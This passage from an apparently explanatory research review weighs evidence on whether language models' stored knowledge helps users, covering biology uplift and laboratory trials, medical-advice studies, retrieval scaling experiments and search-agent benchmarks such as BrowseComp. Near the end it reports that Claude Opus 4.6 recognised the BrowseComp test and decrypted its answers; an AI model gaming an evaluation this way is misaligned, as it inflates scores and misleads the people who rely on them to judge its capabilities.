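The pairs took two working days, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 without AI, with an average of 72.5. An estimate is much weaker evidence than a control group, but this one would have to be very wrong for the model to have saved no time, since even a quarter of the average is about 18 working days.

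### Why the gains grew

Anthropic attributes the contrast with RAND's result to substantial improvement in models between late 2023 and mid-2025. The best support for this comes from a single trial, in which participants with Mythos Preview made fewer critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.6, on the same task and with the same amount of time. But people with the still older Opus 4.5 did better than those with Opus 4.6, which is a reason for caution. The Opus 4.5 group were different people and had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours, and with ten people in a group, a difference of one failure could easily be chance.

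Refusals probably explain some of the change. In the RAND trial, people went back to search engines when models refused to answer. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, about 90% of participants with models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty. A model adds nothing when it refuses to answer, so the 2024 results may understate how much knowledge models had already stored. None of these trials compared groups using the same model with and without refusals, so we can't tell how much refusals mattered.

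Longer tasks are a less convincing explanation, because the RAND teams had more time than anyone in the later trials and showed no gain. Task length may still account for part of the difference from OpenAI's study, where half an hour on each task left little time to ask follow-up questions or correct mistakes.

The tests changed as well. RAND's experts scored a plan partly on its practicality, which depends on much more than biological knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of troubleshooting questions, is hard even for experts who can search. A test like this can show whether models help where search fails, but it will also show a larger gain than a test of questions people actually ask, many of which a search engine answers well.

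### Small groups and developers' own tests

The small size of some groups is a serious weakness. In the Mythos Preview control group of six, one person making six more critical failures than the others would have raised the group's average by one. The Scale AI and SecureBio trial collected many more answers, but all the answers to its shorter questions came from ten people. If those ten were unusually poor at searching or unusually good at using models, more answers from them would not correct for it.

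Participants inevitably know whether they have a model, and those without one may expect to fail and give up early. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, people could stop once they felt they had made no recent progress, which might have made this worse. Graders can more easily work without knowing who used a model, as OpenAI's did, and multiple-choice tests largely avoid grader bias because they have an answer key.

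People with a model can also score higher on written tasks because their answers are longer, and a longer answer has more chances to match a rubric. OpenAI noted that language models tend to produce long answers, whereas people who search don't always record every relevant detail they find. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear. Answer length can't explain the gains on the virology and pathogen tests, where people only had to select the correct statements.

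Developers have run several of these trials on their own models. Anthropic used outside graders for some of its tests, but it chose the tasks, the thresholds and what to publish. Its incentives are mixed, because a high score makes its model look capable but can also oblige the company to add costly safeguards. The general finding does not depend on Anthropic, since the UK AI Security Institute and Zhang and colleagues both found large gains with models they had not developed.

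### How much of the gain came from stored knowledge

Many of the people with models also had AI search. Scale AI and SecureBio's participants could ask Gemini Deep Research to find and summarise sources, and Mythos Preview had its own search and research tools. None of the trials used the two-by-two design, so none measured how much the models' stored knowledge contributed.

Among the trials with people, OpenAI's 2024 study comes closest to testing whether a model's stored knowledge adds anything to web search. Its GPT-4 had no browsing tool, so anything the model added came from its parameters, either as knowledge or as skill in using that knowledge. The gains were small and could have been due to chance.

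The standalone models in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial provide stronger evidence. They answered the short questions from a single prompt, apparently without searching. They averaged 41.1% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31.0% for experts with the internet and 10.4% for novices with the internet. On these questions, the models did better with what was in their parameters than either group did with what it could find on the web in the time allowed, though better reasoning could explain part of their lead.

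In the long virology task, all the novices received the key scientific paper at the start, and those with models did no better than those without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper turned the task from finding literature into interpreting it. If so, the models may have helped on other tasks mainly by supplying information that novices would not have found, rather than through reasoning.

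This is only one task with about 15 participants. Some models refused to help with it, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. Models made the largest difference on the programming task, but participants had to produce working code, so much of that gain could have come from the models' programming skill rather than from stored biological facts.

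## Laboratory, health and study tasks: when a knowledgeable model does not help its user

In several of the written biology tests, models working by themselves scored higher than the novices who used them. That difference is

gap = S(model alone) − S(person + model)

The gap is separate from uplift. Suppose a model scores 90 by itself and raises its user's score from 40 to 50. The uplift is 10 points, and the gap between the model's score and the assisted user's score is 40. If the user had copied the model's answers, the uplift would have been 50.

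To benefit from a model's stored knowledge, people have to describe their problem well enough, get a correct answer, and then believe it and act on it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the model helps in only 0.8³, or about 51%, of cases. Exam questions avoid most of this difficulty because an expert has already described the problem and nobody has to act on the answer.

### Novices in a laboratory

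In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which novices did practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the results. Earlier laboratory trials had been small or short, including a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that compared novices using an AI reasoning model with novices using only the internet.

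Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and gave them an equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other 76 had the internet with chatbots and AI search answers blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before learning which group they were in. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals are less likely to explain a weak result here than in the 2024 trials.

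The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks, which together represent the steps of making a virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three.

So few people succeeded that this comparison is not very informative. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates it found, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results for single tasks, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, are more useful:

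| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). People with models finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference.

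After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no gain, but they estimated the probability of some gain at about 86%. The trial therefore weakly supports a modest benefit and is fairly good evidence against a large one. Zhang and colleagues had found a much larger gain on written problems, where novices' odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high when they had models.

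People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because someone who gets far into a task is also counted at every earlier step.

Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access came to think the models were helping them less, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

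### Wrong advice before the practical work

In one of the core tasks, people first had to work out which of the supplied materials to use and how to combine them, which they could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 60 people with access to models requested materials for this task, and the researchers coded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 people went on to complete the task, which made it look as though most lacked practical skill.

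A team from SecureBio and RAND then read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. The team recounted everyone by what they used in their last attempt:

| People with models who… | Number |
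|---|---:|
| were in the trial | 77 |
| requested materials | 60 |
| used the right materials | 33 |
| also used a suitable method | 29 |
| completed the task | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not complete the task, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If the other 31 had also had workable plans and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group.

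The 32% is a best case, because someone who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the practical work even with the right ones, and people in the internet-only group probably chose badly too. In the original analysis, people with models first requested materials sooner than people without, but the two groups requested the right materials about equally often, so the models seem to have sped up this decision without making it more accurate.

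The models often recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better, so they suggest that a new trial could find a larger gain. The original trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, but most of that cost is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is straightforward.

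### Medical advice for the public

The models in the laboratory trial were often wrong, but a University of Oxford trial found a large gap even with models that could usually answer correctly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants were asked to imagine having the problem, name the conditions that might explain it, and choose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

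One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each case, and other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

When the researchers gave a model the full description, it almost always named at least one relevant condition. It did so less often when a participant described the problem in conversation:

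| Model | Given the full description | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants themselves named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they used. The control group did significantly better, and its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with models named a relevant condition, then about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and overall only 43% of those choices were right.

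The average rate fell from 95% to 69% when a member of the public had to describe the problem, and to less than 35% in that person's own answer. Most of the loss came from people not using correct suggestions they had received.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited what the model could suggest. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

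The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, who leads the laboratory that ran the trial, said that "AI has the medical knowledge", but that people struggle to get useful advice from it.

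Unlike most of the biology trials, this trial mainly compared people using a model with people using their usual methods, so it can't show how well people would do with both. The cases were mostly common conditions, which participants might recognise without help. Bean and colleagues note that the results might differ for rare conditions, where a model's broad knowledge should be more useful. Participants received £2.25 each and were only imagining the symptoms, so they had less reason to persist than a worried patient would.

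One of the three models, Command R+, could search the web before answering. Its users did no better than users of the other two, so the models' reliance on stored knowledge does not fully explain the users' difficulties.

### Choosing products and learning

People may also do worse with a model because they trust it too readily. Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft asked people to research and compare products using either a search tool based on a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those who used the model finished sooner, typed fewer queries and enjoyed the task more. When the model's information was reliable, they decided about as accurately as people using the search engine. When the model made mistakes, they relied on it too much and made worse decisions. In a second experiment, highlighting doubtful parts of the answers helped people notice many more errors.

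A model's advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study in which the share of people willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% when they had AI advice, and their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. If all the other answers were wrong, the advice tripled the share of wrong answers, from 29% to 88%. The study measures what bad advice can do, not how often models give it.

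Some trials measured what people learned instead of whether they got a task right. In several experiments, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found that people who researched a topic with ChatGPT gained shallower knowledge than people who used web search. One experiment, with about 800 people, used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. The ChatGPT users still gained shallower knowledge, and only about a quarter of participants clicked on a link.

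Melumad's explanation is that people who search learn by having to work out how information from different sources fits together. So the effort that makes the use premise doubtful also benefits the searcher. A model can save someone an hour of comparing pages, but they may then know less when they next face a similar problem without the model.

A model can also act as a tutor, and one researcher on the 2023 hackathon paper argued that this is what makes it valuable. Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the University of Cambridge tested an AI tutor on students aged 16 to 18 at an English college. The students worked on difficult mathematics questions in two 20-minute rounds, with help from a teacher, the AI tutor or a search engine with its AI features turned off. The AI tutor was a simplified version of Khan Academy's Khanmigo, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can we… examine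 the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025). Like the teachers, it gave hints rather than answers.

张 (2026), in *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, reports that students with a teacher solved the most problems. Students with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second round than students with a teacher. Afterwards, 32% of the search group felt stressed, compared with 19% of the AI group and 6% of the teacher group. Each group had about 50 students, all from one college, so these percentages represent roughly 16, 10 and 3 people. Ennion suggests that teachers are better at noticing when a student is confused or frustrated, and at changing their approach. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, quotes the abstract, in which the researchers conclude that an AI tutor may "sustain engagement" without providing everything a human tutor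 does.

The teachers' knowledge and the model's probably both covered all the mathematics these students needed, so the teachers' advantage is unlikely to have come from knowing more. The trial is poor evidence about the value of stored answers because the tutor withheld them by design.

Students may not ask for help even when it is available. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where randomly chosen students used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. But students seldom asked the AI tutor for help, even after making a mistake, so the practice exercises may account for much of this gain.

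### Which explanations fit the results

The best explanation for these trials is that people new to a subject can't tell a model's good advice from its bad advice. In the Oxford trial, people lost most of the benefit after the model had suggested a relevant condition. In the laboratory trial, nearly half of the people who requested materials used the wrong ones in their last attempt, though they had weeks to check the models' advice online. Experts might have noticed both kinds of error. People who search the web also struggle to judge what they find, but they can see when two pages disagree.

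Poor questions also explain part of the gap. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients received the same case descriptions, consulted the same three models, and named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations. The models could therefore have helped people much more than they did. But the simulated patients had medical knowledge of their own, so they may have been better than people at recognising the right suggestion as well as at describing the symptoms.

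More practice at prompting might not be enough. In the laboratory trial, neither people who used the models more nor those who uploaded more images were significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Better questions from the model might help more. Doctors interview their patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

The high ratings for YouTube suggest that people learn some techniques more easily by watching them than by reading about them. Practical skill was an obstacle, since 17 people with models had a workable plan for assembling DNA and still failed. But the need for demonstration does not seem to be the main reason that models did not help. Models seem to have helped most with growing cells, which depends heavily on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. They did not help with assembling DNA, where people could make the crucial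 early decision at a computer.

YouTube may have reduced the models' measured benefit in another way. Both groups could watch its videos, which may be partial substitutes for the models, so the models could add only what people had not already learned. A trial that blocked YouTube might have found a larger uplift, but it would have been less relevant to the sceptic's argument, because anyone with the internet can watch the videos.

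The age of the models matters more for the laboratory result than for the medical one. The laboratory models gave wrong advice that newer models have stopped giving, so a repeat of that trial could well find a clearer benefit. In the Oxford trial, the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full description, so more medical knowledge could add only a few points. To help users more, newer models would have to ask about missing symptoms and make clear which suggestions to take most seriously.

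## Retrieved text as a substitute for stored knowledge, or a complement

People in these trials often failed to use a model's correct advice, so the trials can't show whether a model's stored knowledge still matters once it can look things up. Researchers can test this more directly by giving documents to models without human users and varying how much knowledge the models have stored. If the machine-search premise is right, a model with little stored knowledge should do about as well as one with a lot, provided that both reason equally well and can reach the same text.

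### How retrieval works

The most common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, used a typical version with six steps:

1. **Split.** Software cuts the documents into passages, here 900 tokens long. Neighbouring passages overlap, so a sentence cut off at the end of one usually appears whole in the next.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them here), so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
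3. **Index.** Software compresses the vectors and groups similar ones together. For a library of 20 billion tokens, the compressed vectors took up about 3 gigabytes and the text itself up to 80.
4. **Match.** The embedding model turns the question into a vector q. The software then looks in the most promising groups for the passages whose vectors d give the highest value of q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆.
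5. **Insert.** The software puts the best five passages in the language model's input, ahead of the question.
6. **Answer.** The language model predicts an answer from the passages, the question and whatever it has stored.

If the passage that answers the question ranks sixth, the model never receives it.

Early work on retrieval raised the hope that a small model with a large library of text could match a large model. REALM (2020) was among the first systems to train a language model and its retrieval software together. RETRO (2022) used a very large library to match models with more parameters, and Atlas (2022) let developers update the library without retraining the model. According to Singh and colleagues, this work did not settle how much retrieval helps as a model's stored knowledge grows.

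### Varying the model and the library

Singh and colleagues trained models of six sizes from scratch, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the models libraries of up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection. Some libraries contained only text the model had not trained on, and others only text it had. They tested the models on nine sets of questions about science, common sense and general facts.

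Their main measure was the model's loss on the right answer. Let n be the number of parameters in billions and d the number of training tokens in billions. Without retrieval, the loss was close to

P = A × n^(−α) + B × d^(−β) + L₀

A larger model has a smaller first term, more training shrinks the middle one, and L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data. With a library of r billion tokens, the loss became

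L = P − C × n^(−δ) × s^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηr)

Everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval. Here s is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by ten. Retrieval helps every model by the same amount if δ and ζ are zero, and helps small and lightly trained models more if they are positive. Singh and colleagues fitted the constants separately for each set of questions, and the formula predicted held-out results with an average error of about 6%.

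Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine sets. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, δ was about 0.81. A model a tenth of the size, with the same training per parameter, would therefore gain about 6.5 times as much from retrieval (10^0.81).

Because the gain grows with the logarithm, each further increase in the library adds less. The constant η reached its maximum permitted value of a million on every set, so going from 1 billion to 20 billion library tokens raises the logarithm only from 13.8 to 16.8, which makes the gain about 22% larger. In the actual measurements, a library with one token for each of the model's parameters already gave a median of 91% of the largest gain.

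A small library may still be inadequate for obscure facts. Many of the retrieved passages matched the topic without containing the answer, and such passages can make the right answer more probable without settling it. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested 500 questions about obscure facts on a library of 500,000 Wikipedia passages, and no retrieval method found a single passage with the answer.

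Retrieval also helped when the library contained only text the model had been trained on. For models with 728 million parameters or more, retrieving this text gave 72–92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text. These models clearly couldn't recall everything useful in their training documents, so retrieval does more than keep a model up to date, at least for small models.

Singh and colleagues also calculated how much further training a library could replace. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the answer depended on how much training the model had already had:

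| Training tokens per parameter | Training tokens replaced by each library token |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 13.6 |

Retrieval looks better further down the table mainly because additional training helped less there. Retrieval also tended to reduce loss by less as training increased.

### Likelihood and accuracy give different answers

By this measure, stored knowledge and retrieval are substitutes, because a model that has learned more gains less from retrieval. But a lower loss on the right answer doesn't guarantee that the model will choose it. When Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to the error rate on six multiple-choice sets, both exponents were negative on every set. Larger and more heavily trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval, which makes the two complements.

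On the harder of two sets of school science questions, ten times as much training per parameter reduced the gain in likelihood by about 30% but made the gain in accuracy more than six times as large.

Both can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and a wrong answer 10%. Retrieval raises the right answer to 4%, which reduces the loss by log 4, or about 1.4, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. A larger model starts with 30% for the right answer and 35% for a wrong one. Retrieval raises the right answer to 40%, which reduces the loss by only about 0.3, but the model now chooses the right answer.

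Accuracy matters more to anyone who uses a model, so this counts against the machine-search premise. But it is not strong evidence that stored facts made the difference. The larger and better-trained models stored more facts, but they were probably also better at reading, and the formula has no separate term for reading ability. The accuracy result also leaves out Natural Questions and SimpleQA, the two sets that most resemble looking up a fact, because the share of exactly correct answers on them hardly changed and Singh and colleagues could not fit the formula to it.

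The largest of these models had only 3 billion parameters, so the fitted constants may not hold for commercial models hundreds of times larger. The retrieval was also basic, since five passages of 900 tokens could fill a model's entire input and the model could not try another query if the passages were unhelpful.

Retrieved text barely helped with GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that already contain all the information needed. The retrieval software often returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. Retrieval was more useful when the model lacked a single fact. One model's answer to when anyone was last on the moon changed from "200 years ago" without retrieval to 1972 with it.

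### When retrieved text makes answers worse

Retrieved text can also lead a model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without the text. Pandey tested small models on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. Each model answered first without documents, to identify the questions it could answer from stored knowledge, and then again with retrieved passages.

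A model with 7 billion parameters knew 18.5% of the answers. With retrieved text, it got 8.0% of the questions it hadn't known right, but its score on the questions it had known fell by 51.2 points. The net effect was

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points

When Pandey instead supplied a passage that always contained the answer, the gain rose to 14.6 points and the loss fell to 41.6, for a net gain of 4.2.

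The more questions a model can already answer, the more correct answers it can lose through retrieval. At these rates of gain and loss, ordinary retrieval would lower the score of any model that could already answer more than 13.5% of the questions. If the same model had used retrieval only for the questions it couldn't answer, it would have kept the 6.5-point gain and lost nothing, but it would have had to identify those questions.

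Several features of the experiment make retrieval look worse than it usually is. The library held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the top five passages included the answer to 16.3% of the questions. Pandey used compressed versions of most of the models and marked answers wrong unless they matched the expected wording. With more generous marking, the 14.6% would have been about 21%. The score on the known questions started at 100% by definition, so it could only fall.

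Compression is not the whole explanation, because an uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B also did worse with retrieval, falling from 24.0% to 17.5% on 200 questions. But the same model can read well when given the right document. Its score on obscure Wikipedia questions rose from 7% to the 66% reported earlier when Lin and colleagues gave it the right document for each one. They used a language model to grade the answers, which avoids penalising a correct answer for its wording.

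Distraction also became less severe as models grew. The loss on known questions fell from 64.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 51.2 at 7 billion, while the gain on unknown questions rose from 4.6 to 8.0. Leading models are far larger, so Pandey's net loss is a poor guide to how they behave.

### When a page contradicts the model's memory

A retrieved page can distract a model if it is irrelevant to the question, and it can also contradict the model's stored answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls the second problem a context-memory conflict, and distinguishes it from conflicts between pages and conflicts within a model's memory.

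Experiments on conflicts between retrieved text and stored knowledge seemed to give contradictory results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) suggests that the swapped names were easier to reject because the rest of the passage still fitted the original name.

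Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In one test, the model saw a single false sentence followed by the question, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (it was Gus Trikonis). In another, the model answered first and saw the false sentence afterwards. A further test, on 100 of the questions, warned the model that the document might contain errors and told it to rely on its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

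| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

With no document, GPT-5.5 had answered 62% of the questions correctly, and one false sentence eliminated almost all of those correct answers. Changing the instruction brought most of them back, so the model still had the knowledge. Well-known facts were also harder to override. After it had already answered, Claude switched to the false answer on 95% of the questions about the most obscure subjects and 72% of those about the most popular.

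These percentages probably exaggerate how readily the models accept false text. Someone who states who directed a film and then asks who directed it may well want the answer from the statement. Each document was also a single sentence, with no source and no other page to check it against. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that results from artificial conflicts don't reliably carry over to real retrieval. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports that models' answers also vary with how authoritative the contradicting text appears.

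However, Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, says that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a practical example in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written his own routine for coordinating several processors, and coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard tool even though they had his code. This is only one anecdote about models that are now a year old, but it suggests that a model may copy a fact from a page more readily than it gives up a coding pattern learned from thousands of programs.

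Current evidence suggests that retrieved pages are a better source of isolated facts than stored knowledge. If a model always follows the page, its stored answer adds nothing when retrieval finds an answer, and the two are close substitutes. Stored knowledge becomes a complement when the model uses it to notice that a page is wrong. The leading models in this experiment could do that, but mostly when told to.

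Training on a document can also help a model use that document's text. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wu and Han, 2025) compared putting retrieved documents in a model's input with training small adapters on them. The adapters alone did not consistently beat the text, and they were much worse for questions that required combining several passages. Using both gave the best results and made the model more likely to follow the documents when they contradicted its older knowledge. The adapters therefore added something even when the text was available, although that alone doesn't make the two complements.

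### A reasoning core that looks things up

If retrieval can supply the facts, developers might not want a model to store them. In the same interview, Karpathy called what a model learns in training a "hazy recollection" and compared the text in its input to working memory. He said a model asked about a book will often be roughly right, but does much better with the chapter in its input. Global Advisors' *Quote* reproduces his proposal to "remove some of the knowledge" and keep a "cognitive core", which would retain problem-solving methods. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* gives the intended size as a few billion parameters. Altman's ideal of a very small model with superhuman reasoning is much the same.

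A core model that stores few facts would need little computing power and could perhaps even run on a phone. *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, by the software engineer Goedecke, gives the example of a request to find the most important email in an inbox, for which a model doesn't need the parameters that store the order of the kings of England. Removing facts might even improve reasoning. *Position*, a 2025 paper by Pulkit Agrawal and co-authors, tested models on algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and found that their reasoning transferred poorly. The paper attributes this to the way training ties reasoning to particular knowledge, and proposes separating the two.

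Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be separated so cleanly from knowledge. People learn to reason from concrete examples, and a model that lost the examples might also lose the technique. Reasoning itself may also need many parameters. Larger models seem to form broader concepts, such as "animal" or "pet" where a small model has only "dog", and a small reasoning core might not have room for them. Few people might use even a good core if much larger models remained clearly better.

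*Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) took a step towards such a core. It used a language model to insert search queries and results into ordinary training documents, then trained a new model on them. After "Dante Alighieri was born in", for example, a document might contain a query about his birth, a retrieved passage and then the original continuation, "May 1265". The training loss covered the queries and the original text, but not the retrieved passages. When a passage contained the date, the model could reduce its loss by using the passage instead of memorising the date.

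They call this search-native pretraining. The table shows the models' average scores on eight sets of factual questions:

| Parameters | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 million | 8.8% | 24.8% | 16.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 13.5% | 30.3% | 16.8 |
| 3.3 billion | 14.6% | 32.0% | 17.4 |

With search, the smallest model scored slightly higher than SmolLM3-3B (23.6%), a conventional model trained with about 6,700 times as much computing power. Only the small model could search, so the comparison mostly shows how valuable search is.

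The largest and smallest models give a rough version of the two-by-two design. Their interaction is 32.0 − 14.6 − 24.8 + 8.8 = +1.4 points, which is within the margin of error of zero, so on average the larger model gained about as much from search as the smaller one. But it gained 3.8 points less than the smaller model on one set of trivia questions and 5.5 points more on Natural Questions. The two models also differed in reasoning ability as well as stored knowledge.

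A fairer test of the training method compares models of the same size that can all search and were trained with about the same computing power. After search-heavy fine-tuning, the models that had learned to search from the start led the conventional models by 3.8 points at the smallest size and 2.5 at the largest. Part of their advantage came from writing better queries, since the conventional models improved more when Ponkshe and colleagues gave every model queries written by a much stronger model.

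The new models did slightly worse than conventional ones on general tests of language and common sense after pretraining, but about as well after fine-tuning. This weakly supports the idea of a core, since moving some facts out of the parameters did little lasting damage to other abilities. But the models still stored many facts (the largest answered 31% of one set of trivia questions correctly without search), so the experiment doesn't test Goedecke's objection to removing nearly all of a model's knowledge.

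The models trained to search also changed their answers more readily to match what they retrieved, even when it was false. One edited passage, for example, gave Albert Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879. Ponkshe and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because developers can correct such a model by updating its sources. On the open web, where nobody has checked the sources, this tendency would also make the model easier to mislead.

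## Search agents and whether stored knowledge still matters

In basic retrieval, a model receives one set of passages and has to answer even if none of them helps. A search agent can identify what the results lack and search again, so it may find after dozens of queries something the first one missed. If search can replace a model's stored knowledge, it should come closest to doing so in search agents.

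### How a deep research agent works

A deep research agent is a search agent that writes long reports. Chen, Faria and colleagues say in *DR Tulu 2* that a single attempt at a hard question often takes hundreds of searches.

For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), Fan and colleagues gave 11 models the same three tools: a search tool that returned up to ten results per query, a tool that fetched whole pages, and one that ran Python code. Each model could take at most 250 steps, and everything it had read and written stayed in its input, up to 256,000 tokens (about the length of a long novel). Many commercial agents summarise older material when the input fills up, so they can continue for longer.

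The model has to choose each query, decide which results to open, judge whether a name on a page could be the answer, and decide when to stop. Stored knowledge can affect all these choices.

### What people and agents score on BrowseComp

The best-known test of search agents is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. A typical question asks for a school's name and gives only a few clues, such as a three-day event it held in 2002. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers made sure that another person could not find the answer within ten minutes and that the models of the time could not find it at all.

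Fan and colleagues asked people to try BrowseComp questions using only web search. The participants had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and they solved 30% of the questions.

Agents now do far better. The table combines scores that developers reported in 2026, taken from R&D World (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Steel.dev and LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*.

| System | Reported | Score |
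|---|---|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents working together | June | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents working together | July | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | 92.1% |
| LongCat-2.5 | November | 91.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.8% |
| AREX-2 | September | 84.0% |

Some of these points may have been too easy to earn. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers have leaked onto the web through papers, blog posts and code repositories, where an agent can come across them. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

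AREX-2 is the most interesting entry for the machine-search premise because it has only 27 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has about 100 times as many and scored just 7 points more. Chen and colleagues report a similar result for an agent with 4 billion parameters, whose average score across ten tests matched those of general models nearly 100 times its size. Both small agents had special training in research, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. But they show that a model can search very well without room for much stored knowledge.

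### Taking away the tools, then the evidence

A high BrowseComp score doesn't prove that the agent found its answers by searching. Fan and colleagues therefore removed all the tools and gave each model four attempts at every question. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly at least once. Across six models and four tests, the average was 38.9%.

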